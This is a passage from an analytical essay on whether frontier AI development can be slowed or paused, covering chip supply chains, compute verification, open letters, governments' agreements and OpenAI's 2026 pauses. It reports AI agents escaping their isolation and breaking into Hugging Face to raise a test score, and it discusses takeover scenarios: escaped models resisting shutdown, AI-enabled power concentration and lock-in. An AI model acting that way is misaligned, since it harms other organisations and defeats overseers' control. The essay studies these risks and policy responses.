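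Nuclear weapons are also a less simple case than Mechanize suggests. Nobody prevented their invention, but most countries that could have built them chose not to, which is a considerable success if the goal was to keep the number of nuclear-armed countries small rather than to have no bombs at all. AI Impacts warns that AI may not allow such partial success. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, but a single very powerful AI system might threaten everyone, in which case a treaty that stopped all but nine countries from building one would still fail.

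Maas doesn't expect restraint to be easy. Governments dropped some past projects because the projects were far from working and earned nothing along the way, or because one institution controlled them and could end them by itself. AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage and has many developers. Maas claims only that people should be less sure that restraint is impossible, and the evidence supports this claim.

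### Slowing, pausing and reversing

The evidence is stronger for slowing technologies than for stopping them or giving them up. Rules slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, the construction of American reactors and, after 1976, research on recombinant DNA. Some of those rules have lasted more than fifty years, despite some cheating and some countries' refusal to join. A slowdown of AI could survive the same problems, unless it had to stop every developer from building one particular system.

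The two clearest examples of a pause were both short. The DNA moratorium gave scientists enough time to write rules that worked. The suspension of leaded petrol ended with a reassuring report, and the pollution continued for about fifty more years. What people did during the pause mattered more than its length. The DNA researchers agreed on precautions in case the danger was real, while the officials studying petrol looked for proof of harm and let sales resume when they did not find it quickly. An AI pause with no agreed conditions for restarting could end as the petrol suspension did.

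Recombinant DNA also shows a drawback of pausing, because researchers learned that it was safe largely by doing experiments. *Technology Speed Limits* similarly argues that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments now looks premature, since stronger models had not done significant harm and people had learned a lot about the dangers from them. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

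Countries have given up CFCs, leaded petrol and chemical weapons, and some have given up nuclear power. Most of these reversals took decades, and people needed substitutes for the commercial products. Withdrawing a dangerous AI model may be practical if users can switch to a safer one, but withdrawing AI in general would be more like giving up electricity, which has no precedent.

History is least encouraging about how quickly people react to a danger. Thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, 18 between Hiroshima and the first nuclear test ban, and almost 50 between the refinery deaths and serious cuts in leaded gasoline. Biologists acted only about a year after the first worrying experiment with recombinant DNA, because those who saw the danger were doing the work themselves and did not have to persuade a government first. AI researchers could also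 refuse to build a particular kind of system, but most work for companies whose investors expect them to build it.

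## Can AI development be stopped, and what happened when people tried?

The strongest physical objection to the bobsled view is that gravity keeps a sled moving, while AI companies have to keep paying for chips, electricity and skilled staff. If suppliers withhold enough of any one of these, development slows or stops, even if the companies want to continue. But whoever cuts the supply also needs a way to tell whether rivals have stopped.

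### Where could someone cut the supply?

The AI supply chain has the fewest suppliers at the steps furthest from the finished model. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia designs for AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory those chips need. A few governments could therefore halt the growth of AI computing power without any AI company's consent.

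| Supply | Who controls it | How soon a cut would slow AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | One company, for the most advanced type | After years, because existing factories keep running | Phones and ordinary computers need the same machines |
| Advanced chips | TSMC, Nvidia, three memory makers | After months | Smuggling, and chips already sold |
| Large data centres | Cloud companies, AI developers, governments | At once | Owners can move work to smaller sites |
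| Frontier companies | A few firms, mostly in the US | At once | Foreign rivals carry on, and staff can join them |

A ban on ASML's sales would be easy to enforce but would hardly affect this year's models. An order to shut down a data centre takes effect the same day, but only if officials know the data centre exists and have power over its owner.

American policy towards China gives some idea of how well such cuts work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the chip embargo was. DeepSeek still released near-frontier models a few months later. Other buyers got chips through smugglers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security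 Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

The restrictions therefore slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. But the rules were meant to keep China behind, so the Chinese government had a strong reason to help its companies get around them. If it had agreed to a limit on both countries, it could have policed its own buyers instead.

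### How would anyone know that development had stopped?

Chips are easier to track than software. TSMC knows how many it ships, so governments could require a register of who owns each large batch. A trusted server can also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

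Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a method for finding out what AI chips are doing (Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model). Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the weights it is working on. Inspectors pick chips at random, and the owner has to explain their fingerprints by repeating small parts of the training. Inspectors don't need to check every chip, because if 1% of the chips are secretly training a forbidden model, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The method fails if owners can tamper with the records or hide chips from the register.

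Newer training methods also make cheating harder to spot. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards the good attempts. Most of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and this work looks much like answering customers' questions. Companies can also spread it over several sites more easily than they can spread older kinds of training.

The secret site may not need to be very large, either. AI researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported this in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15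 FLOP a second and achieves perhaps 40% of that in training. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^26 FLOP in under ten months, using about 14 megawatts of electricity, which is less than many ordinary data centres use.

A secret project would also need the research methods that companies such as Anthropic have developed. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments, and only a small part into the final training of released models. A secret project that had to repeat those experiments would need far more chips than one that had stolen the methods and could skip most of them. Inspections therefore work better if companies also keep their research secret, but inspectors need companies to be open, so the two aims conflict.

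### Why limits on training compute weaken

Training compute is convenient to base a law on because a company can calculate it before training begins. California's SB 53, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that many of the best models of 2026 could fall below that threshold, depending on how officials count training done after the main run.

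A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though anything from five to 14 months fitted their data. At the eight-month rate, training a model as good as today's would take an eighth of the compute in two years.

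For the leading companies this estimate is probably out of date. Cotra's calculation from METR's assessment implies that Anthropic's software has recently been getting more efficient two to three times as fast as before:

| Pace of improvement | Halving time | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2023 estimate | 8 months | 1/8 |
| Twice as fast | 4 months | 1/64 |
| Three times as fast | 2.7 months | 1/512 |

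The last two rows are rough estimates, because they multiply an uncertain old rate by an uncertain speed-up, and they describe one company. But they suggest that a regulator who wanted to hold AI at its present level would have to lower a limit of 10^27 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^25 within two years. Many more organisations can afford a training run of that size, so inspectors would have to watch many more places.

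The price of using AI has fallen at a different rate. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure covers the cost of running a finished model, so it doesn't show how fast a limit on training should fall.

Limits on a company's total research compute should weaken more slowly, because restricting experiments also slows the discoveries that would undermine the limits.

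### The first calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No lab paused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. OpenAI could therefore have met part of the request with little disruption, but it did not promise to. Musk announced his own AI company that July.

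In October 2025, the institute published a statement that went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. In the organisers' own polling, 64% of Americans agreed with the demand and 5% supported the status quo. No government imposed the ban. The poll suggests that many people dislike the race, but it didn't measure what they would give up to end it.

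Nolan reports that the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. The Anthropic withdrawal was the first forced halt, but it applied to finished products, and neither order stopped the companies from training their next models.

### Pacing the Frontier

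*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The employees wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world had no tools for slowing everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

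A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one count, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind.

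The signatories had not agreed to slow down. Peter Wildeford, a policy expert who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they were asking for the option to pause but didn't want a pause. According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". On Ball's reading, governments could successfully pace AI while it kept accelerating.

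Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for being too soft. In response to its opening statement that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed", he wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers were arguing about such numbers. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, two of the things the signatories wanted time for, would work against self-improving machines. Mowshowitz agreed with much of this but thought the letter had to be vague to get so many signatures. Critics on the other side thought the letter would lead to international tyranny or was a way for companies to protect their profits.

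The signatories probably improved on the 2023 letter by recognizing that an agreement needs ways to measure and inspect AI development, and that governments can start building those without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The case for delaying AI may also have become stronger. One commenter Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing AI was as pointless as slightly delaying a roller coaster. He changed his mind after seeing how much faster AI agents had made the best safety researchers, and now thinks an extra six months could decide the outcome.

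### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, each time after AI agents reached the internet from a system that was supposed to block their access.

The first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted this work piece by piece. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication.

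OpenAI used the time to better isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. Other companies did not join in. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

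In August, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and demanded that they pause AI development. He quoted their own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model if it could not reduce the model's critical risks. OpenAI had said that it would "halt further development" at a critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. Sanders argued that it was time to keep these promises, and warned that senators would act if the companies did not.

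OpenAI had decided on 7 August that its coming model, Astra, might have reached its critical threshold for cyberattacks. It imposed stricter security and kept much of the work on Astra paused until it met the new standard. But Mowshowitz reports that Altman still intended to release Astra soon, and OpenAI had released it by 11 September. OpenAI kept its promise only if the new safeguards were strong enough, which it judged for itself, and a company can keep such a promise without slowing down much.

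Pressure for a joint slowdown grew in early September. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to pace development together. Altman told employees that he was considering a voluntary pause with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. That week, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was running short of chips to meet demand for Astra.

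The second pause began after an incident on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the training run involved and then all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) that the company said it would resume after confirming the repair and having experts try to break the system again. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

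OpenAI reacted to both incidents much faster than a legislature could have. But the second incident happened only 33 days after the company described its improved isolation, so the first pause was not long or thorough enough to fix the problem.

### What governments have agreed

Several governments and companies signed agreements in the autumn of 2026, but none required anyone to slow down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a set of voluntary commitments between AI companies and President Trump. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors could help with a later slowdown because they would already be familiar with the companies.

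Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree on a global framework within a year.

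The United States and China have made some progress on AI, even though China rejected Amodei's plan. In September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither government mentioned a slowdown. The incident channel is still useful, because a government that learns of an accident from its rival has less reason to suspect an attack.

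The narrowest request covered only cryptography research. The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research after their models found weaknesses in codes that people rely on. The agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

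The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing this research, arguing that no one can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. Her objection would apply to AI development as a whole if its methods were equally easy to rediscover. But finding a mathematical weakness can take much less computing power than developing a frontier model, so a pause in cryptography research may be harder to enforce than a pause in AI development.

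### Limits on capability

Companies have also tried to agree on what they would limit. Altman presented three proposals to OpenAI's employees in October, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get all the developers to accept one of them. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" based partly on how well a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

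The measure is called pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Software splits a text into pieces called tokens, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, which researchers normally use, a model with a loss of 0.69 gives the correct token a typical probability of 50%.

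A limit on loss doesn't weaken as training gets more efficient, because a better method lowers the loss and brings the model to the limit sooner. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which happens later and teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. This matters because the work OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, and a limit on loss alone would have allowed it to continue.

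Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's into 1,600, the models' losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Dividing by the number of letters instead would make the scores comparable if both companies test their models on the same text and neither has trained on it.

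OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, supports limits on how far AI can surpass people. But the company has not said what the first threshold is or what evidence a developer would need to pass it, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). One of the main ways to monitor a model today is to read its written reasoning, but Fortune (2026) notes that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect what the model is trying to do.

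The companies kept improving their models while they discussed this. Anthropic's published data include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. 机器之心 describes the November model as significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released.

### Two designs for a longer slowdown

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes using hardware to prevent AGI, with two caps on compute. No one could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP in total, or run one at more than 10^20 FLOP a second, which is roughly what 100,000 H100 chips can do at full speed. The second cap limits how fast a system can think and how many copies can work together. Companies would have to report their large uses of compute, and new chips would need regular permission to keep working, so a regulator could shut down an illegal system by withholding permission. Developers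 would also be liable for any harm caused by systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent.

The caps are simple enough for two rival governments to agree on, and they leave room for most useful AI. But the training cap, which Aguirre set in early 2025, is now at least ten times the compute used to train most of the 2026 Claude models. Developers could go well beyond today's best models without reaching it. Governments could lower the cap, but they would have to keep doing so, and every cut would affect more companies. Requiring chips to have permission to run would also let governments shut down a large part of the economy, and some would misuse that power. Millions of chips already in use don't have this control.

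Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposed in *AI 2040* in 2026, relies more on governments than on a number. It shares its name with a plan that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published in 2025, when he ranked plans by how much political will they need. In Greenblatt's Plan A, a strong international agreement mostly ends the race and allows perhaps ten years of slower development, with heavy investment in safety. In his Plan C, without such an agreement, the leading company gives up some of its lead to make its AI safer. Kokotajlo became considerably more hopeful about the better outcomes after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, though he stressed that his probabilities were guesses.

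The AI Futures Project has also suggested steps the United States could take alone, such as requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety. If a company moved 30% of its research chips to safety but kept the same staff on capabilities, Tadepalli's formula implies that its software progress would slow by about 15%. Mowshowitz likes the idea but sees obvious problems in defining safety work. For instance, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

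He is more interested in another of the group's options, requiring developers to make a safety case, which is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to build or use. OpenAI's safety case before the September incident assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but the model did. Because the assumption was written down, everyone could see that it had failed and that the work had to stop. A regulator could use safety cases in the same way if it had staff able to judge them.

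The main technical objection to a ten-year agreement is that cheating takes less compute each year. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 33,000 in ten years. If the agreement halved the pace of efficiency research, the factor would be about 180, and a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 55. To last ten years, the agreement would have to restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips, and some of that research needs only a few people and modest computers. The monitored developers would have to use the ten years to build defences against whatever a small secret project could make by the end.

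There is also a political objection, shared even by some supporters, that a pause might never end. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter promised to fight any pause that turned into an endless series of impossible tests. An agreement with clear conditions for speeding up again would be easier to sign, but nobody yet knows how to write those conditions for superintelligence.

### What do short pauses tell us about long ones?

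OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a frontier company can halt its most valuable work within days, keep its staff and customers, and start again. This contradicts any version of the bobsled view in which companies cannot stop. It is much weaker evidence about a pause lasting years, because a company loses more ground the longer it pauses while its rivals continue. If a company is three months ahead and its rivals carry on at the same pace, it loses about an eighth of its lead in an 11-day pause. After three months the lead is gone, and customers, investors and ambitious researchers have a reason to leave.

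The pauses also had an obvious end, since OpenAI could resume once it had repaired a fault and tested the repair. A pause that lasts until researchers know how to control superintelligence has no such end, so the pressure to declare success would grow every month. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart, whereas in a binding pause someone else would decide, and companies with billions of dollars at stake would have reason to argue. Anthropic obeyed the government's order for twenty days in June, which suggests that a US government can make an American company comply, at least for a few weeks and when the order applies to finished models.

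In one respect, though, OpenAI's pauses were a harder test than a joint pause would be, because its competitors kept working. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, OpenAI said this put it at a competitive disadvantage. A joint pause would avoid that disadvantage, but the companies would have to trust one another or let inspectors in. No group of frontier companies has yet tried a joint pause, even for a month, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work.

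## What could not be undone, and what does that justify now?

A joint pause would help only if it began while people could still prevent what they feared. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that anyone planning against an AI takeover should ask when people will lose the ability to change the outcome. This point of no return may come years before any AI is in charge.

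Pilots pass a point of no return on every take-off. Before an airliner moves, they calculate a speed called V1 from its weight, the weather and the length of the runway. Once the aircraft passes V1, they can no longer brake to a halt on the runway and have to take off, even if an engine has just failed. The aircraft feels the same on either side of V1, so one pilot watches the speed and calls it out.

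Nobody can calculate a V1 for AI. It depends on what stopping would demand of companies and governments and on what they would be willing to give up, and no instrument measures either. Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the moment could pass while life went on as usual:

- A company has a superhuman system safely isolated, but nobody knows how to control it and rivals are about to release their own.
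- AI companies earn so much that political opposition to slowing down has become too strong.
- AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that governments no longer listen to warnings.

He adds that influence could also drain away over several years, and that this may already have begun.

The idea of a point of no return is easy to abuse, because someone can announce that it has passed, or is a year away, and no measurement will contradict them. Such a claim deserves attention only if the person making it explains what would prevent people from changing course.

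In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the decisive view, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

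### AI that nobody can switch off

The best-known decisive scenario starts from the goals a machine might have. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom argue that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to pursue certain intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and staying switched on. They call this instrumental convergence. In an example that Kasirzadeh traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. It would stop people from switching it off only because it could not otherwise finish the proof. Once copies of it ran on computers that its owner did not control, shutting down the original data centre would not stop it.

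The main objection is that the argument describes a single-minded planner, which AI companies may never build. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against this objection, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company just to get a higher test score. But OpenAI was still able to stop them.

An escaped model would also need computers to run on. A large model takes many chips, and their owner might notice the electricity bill and shut it down. That protection weakens as smaller models become more capable, and as AI gets better at breaking into computers or earning money to rent them.

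### Power in a few hands

Rulers have always needed soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and workers, who can strike. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that a small group with enough AI could do without both. If machines did all the fighting and work, the public would have no labour to withhold and no force to use. The ruler's death might not end the regime, because AI systems could go on enforcing the ruler's wishes. If the regime controlled the whole world, no foreign army could overthrow it either.

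The group might not need a coup. Suppose an AI company starts with 1% of the world economy and grows by 50% a year, while everyone else grows by 3%. After about 12 years it would be as large as the rest of the world economy, and after about 24 it would have 99% of the total. Governments might still exist, but 80,000 Hours doubts that they could enforce decisions the company disliked.

The objection is that power may stay spread out by default. The company in the example would have to keep its lead for 24 years while governments declined to tax it, regulate it or break it up. Several AI companies are now within months of one another, and if the feedback loop in AI research is weak, one may never get far enough ahead. People who hold power today, including voters in democracies, also have a strong interest in keeping it. And a would-be dictator might hesitate to use an AI army if unsure of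 its loyalty. 80,000 Hours accepts these points but thinks a serious risk remains, especially if AI development happens in secret and the people who would object find out too late.

### Rules that outlast everyone

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman use "lock-in" in a wider sense than economists do. They count a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. The feature can keep changing, as long as the range of its possible long-run forms has narrowed.

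Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, summarises how they think AGI could make a constitution last indefinitely:

1. A government, or a group of governments, trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution.
2. It gives the AGI authority over the police and the armed forces, which by then consist mostly of machines.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
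4. It regularly reloads the original version to check that the working copies have not drifted from their goal.

Earlier rulers lacked the fourth step. MacAskill compares it to bringing back James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to say what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving judges to interpret it.

The point of no return could come long before such a system exists. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Anyone hoping to prevent permanent rule would have to act in the first decade, when the leaders' power still looked temporary.

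Sceptics reply that nothing in history has lasted, so there is no reason to expect anything to last now. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison supports him only if the causes of historical change are about to stop. Holden Karnofsky examines these causes in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He thinks advanced technology could remove most of them, including old age, the replacement of one generation by the next, and natural disasters. War and rivalry between societies are harder to remove, because each side would have the new technology too. He suggests that the first country to develop very advanced AI might defeat all the others, or that defence might become so much easier than attack that borders stop moving. He is "far from confident" about any of this.

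He also points out that a free society can become locked in at any time, while a locked-in one can't change back. Over a long enough period, lock-in therefore looks likely, provided the danger persists. If the chance of lock-in is 2% in each decade, it adds up to 64% over 500 years. But if people learn to guard against lock-in and the chance halves every decade, the total stays below 4% however long they wait.

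The first step requires engineers to give an AGI a complicated goal and be sure it has adopted it, which nobody can currently do. If they never learn how, permanent constitutions become less likely, but the risk of machines escaping control rises.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people could lose control without any machine rebelling or any group seizing power. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, so companies depend on workers, who spend their pay on what they want. Governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. If AI did most of the work and its owners paid most of the taxes, every government would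 be in that position. Elections might continue, but politicians would have fewer reasons to care about the result.

Competition would push everyone to hand decisions to AI. A company that kept people in charge would lose business to one that did not, and an army that waited for human approval would lose to a faster one. Kulveit and colleagues also think the usual remedies can make things worse. If a government taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, people would be less poor, but they would depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them.

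Rising wages could hide workers' loss of bargaining power. Suppose total wages start at 60% of the economy and grow by 3% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After 20 years, workers would earn 81% more, but their share of the economy would be under 3%. Because their pay would still be rising, the loss of bargaining power might not become a political issue until they had too little left to win it back.

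Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, which she compares to a frog in slowly heating water, is also gradual but ends in a crash. Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and AI-related fraud, unemployment and distrust reduce that capacity by 5 a year. The society could survive a crisis of size 60 after seven years, when its capacity would be 65, but not after nine, when it would be 55, and no event in between would warn anyone of the change.

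Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both scenarios each change reinforces the next while people hardly react. Real societies have strikes, elections, lawsuits and protest movements. In the example above, if people notice the harm and repair 5 a year, the society can absorb a shock of 100 as long as the repairs continue. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI weakens the means of repair, since strikes depend on workers whom employers can't easily replace. Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years, while people still have that leverage, and it weakens if they don't use their leverage then.

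Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people without jobs could still live well off property, as retirees do. That is plausible as long as courts protect people's property. But the courts are part of a state that may no longer need these people, and those who own nothing would rely on the same state for welfare.

A more basic doubt is whether humanity has ever been in control. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that agriculture arose from competitive pressure and not because anyone chose it. If humanity has never been in control, a future that nobody chose would not be new. Still, farming societies needed farmers, and a ruler who let them all starve would have starved too. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues fear, societies would no longer depend on people in this way.

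### Many decisions at once

Several points of no return could arrive close together. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI systems doing research could produce a century's worth of new technology in under ten years. It imagines everything since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

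People and parliaments would not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. In that time, people would have to settle matters such as who may own resources in space, what rights digital minds have and how to control new weapons. The first answers could be very hard to change, because whoever benefited from them would gain the power to defend them. Some agreements would have to be made before the acceleration. Two countries that don't know which of them will lead have a reason to promise to share power, but the winner loses that reason once the outcome is known.

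One objection is that AI would speed up good decisions too. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that trustworthy superintelligent advisers would help a great deal, but think some of the decisions will come before such advisers do. The tenfold speed-up is also a forecast about all of technology, whereas METR measured a twofold speed-up for a single company's AI models. At twice the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted six and a half days, which is far more manageable than at ten times the speed. Forethought itself expects slower gains in fields such as drug development, where experiments on people take time regardless of the researchers' ability.

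### What is waiting worth?

If some mistakes are permanent, there is a case for delay even if a mistake seems unlikely. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made it in a 1974 paper about building on wild land. A developer can put off building until next year but can't restore the wilderness after building. If more information about the land's value is on its way, building now gives up the chance to use it. That chance has a value, which economists call option value, even to someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

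The same reasoning can be applied to AI with illustrative numbers. Suppose that going ahead with a new generation of AI has a 90% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of a permanent loss of 500. A pause means a loss of 10, and going no further afterwards is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 | 40 |
| Wait and learn which case holds | 0.9 × 100 − 10 | 80 |
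| The same, with a 20% chance that the pause never ends | 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 10 | 62 |
| Wait and learn which case holds with probability k | 90k + 40(1 − k) − 10 | 30 + 50k |

Going ahead is a good bet, with an expected value of 40, but waiting is worth twice as much because anyone who learns that the AI is dangerous can avoid the loss of 500. The third row includes the chance that a pause outlasts its purpose, which lowers the value of waiting by 18 but leaves it well ahead. The chance of a permanent pause would have to exceed 44% for going ahead to be the better choice.

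The last row covers a pause from which people may learn nothing. In that case they go ahead as ignorant as before, and the expected value is 40 minus the 10 lost to the delay. If k is the chance that they do learn, waiting is worth 30 + 50k, which exceeds the 40 from proceeding now only when k is above 0.2. If there is also a 20% chance that the pause never ends, k has to exceed 0.45.

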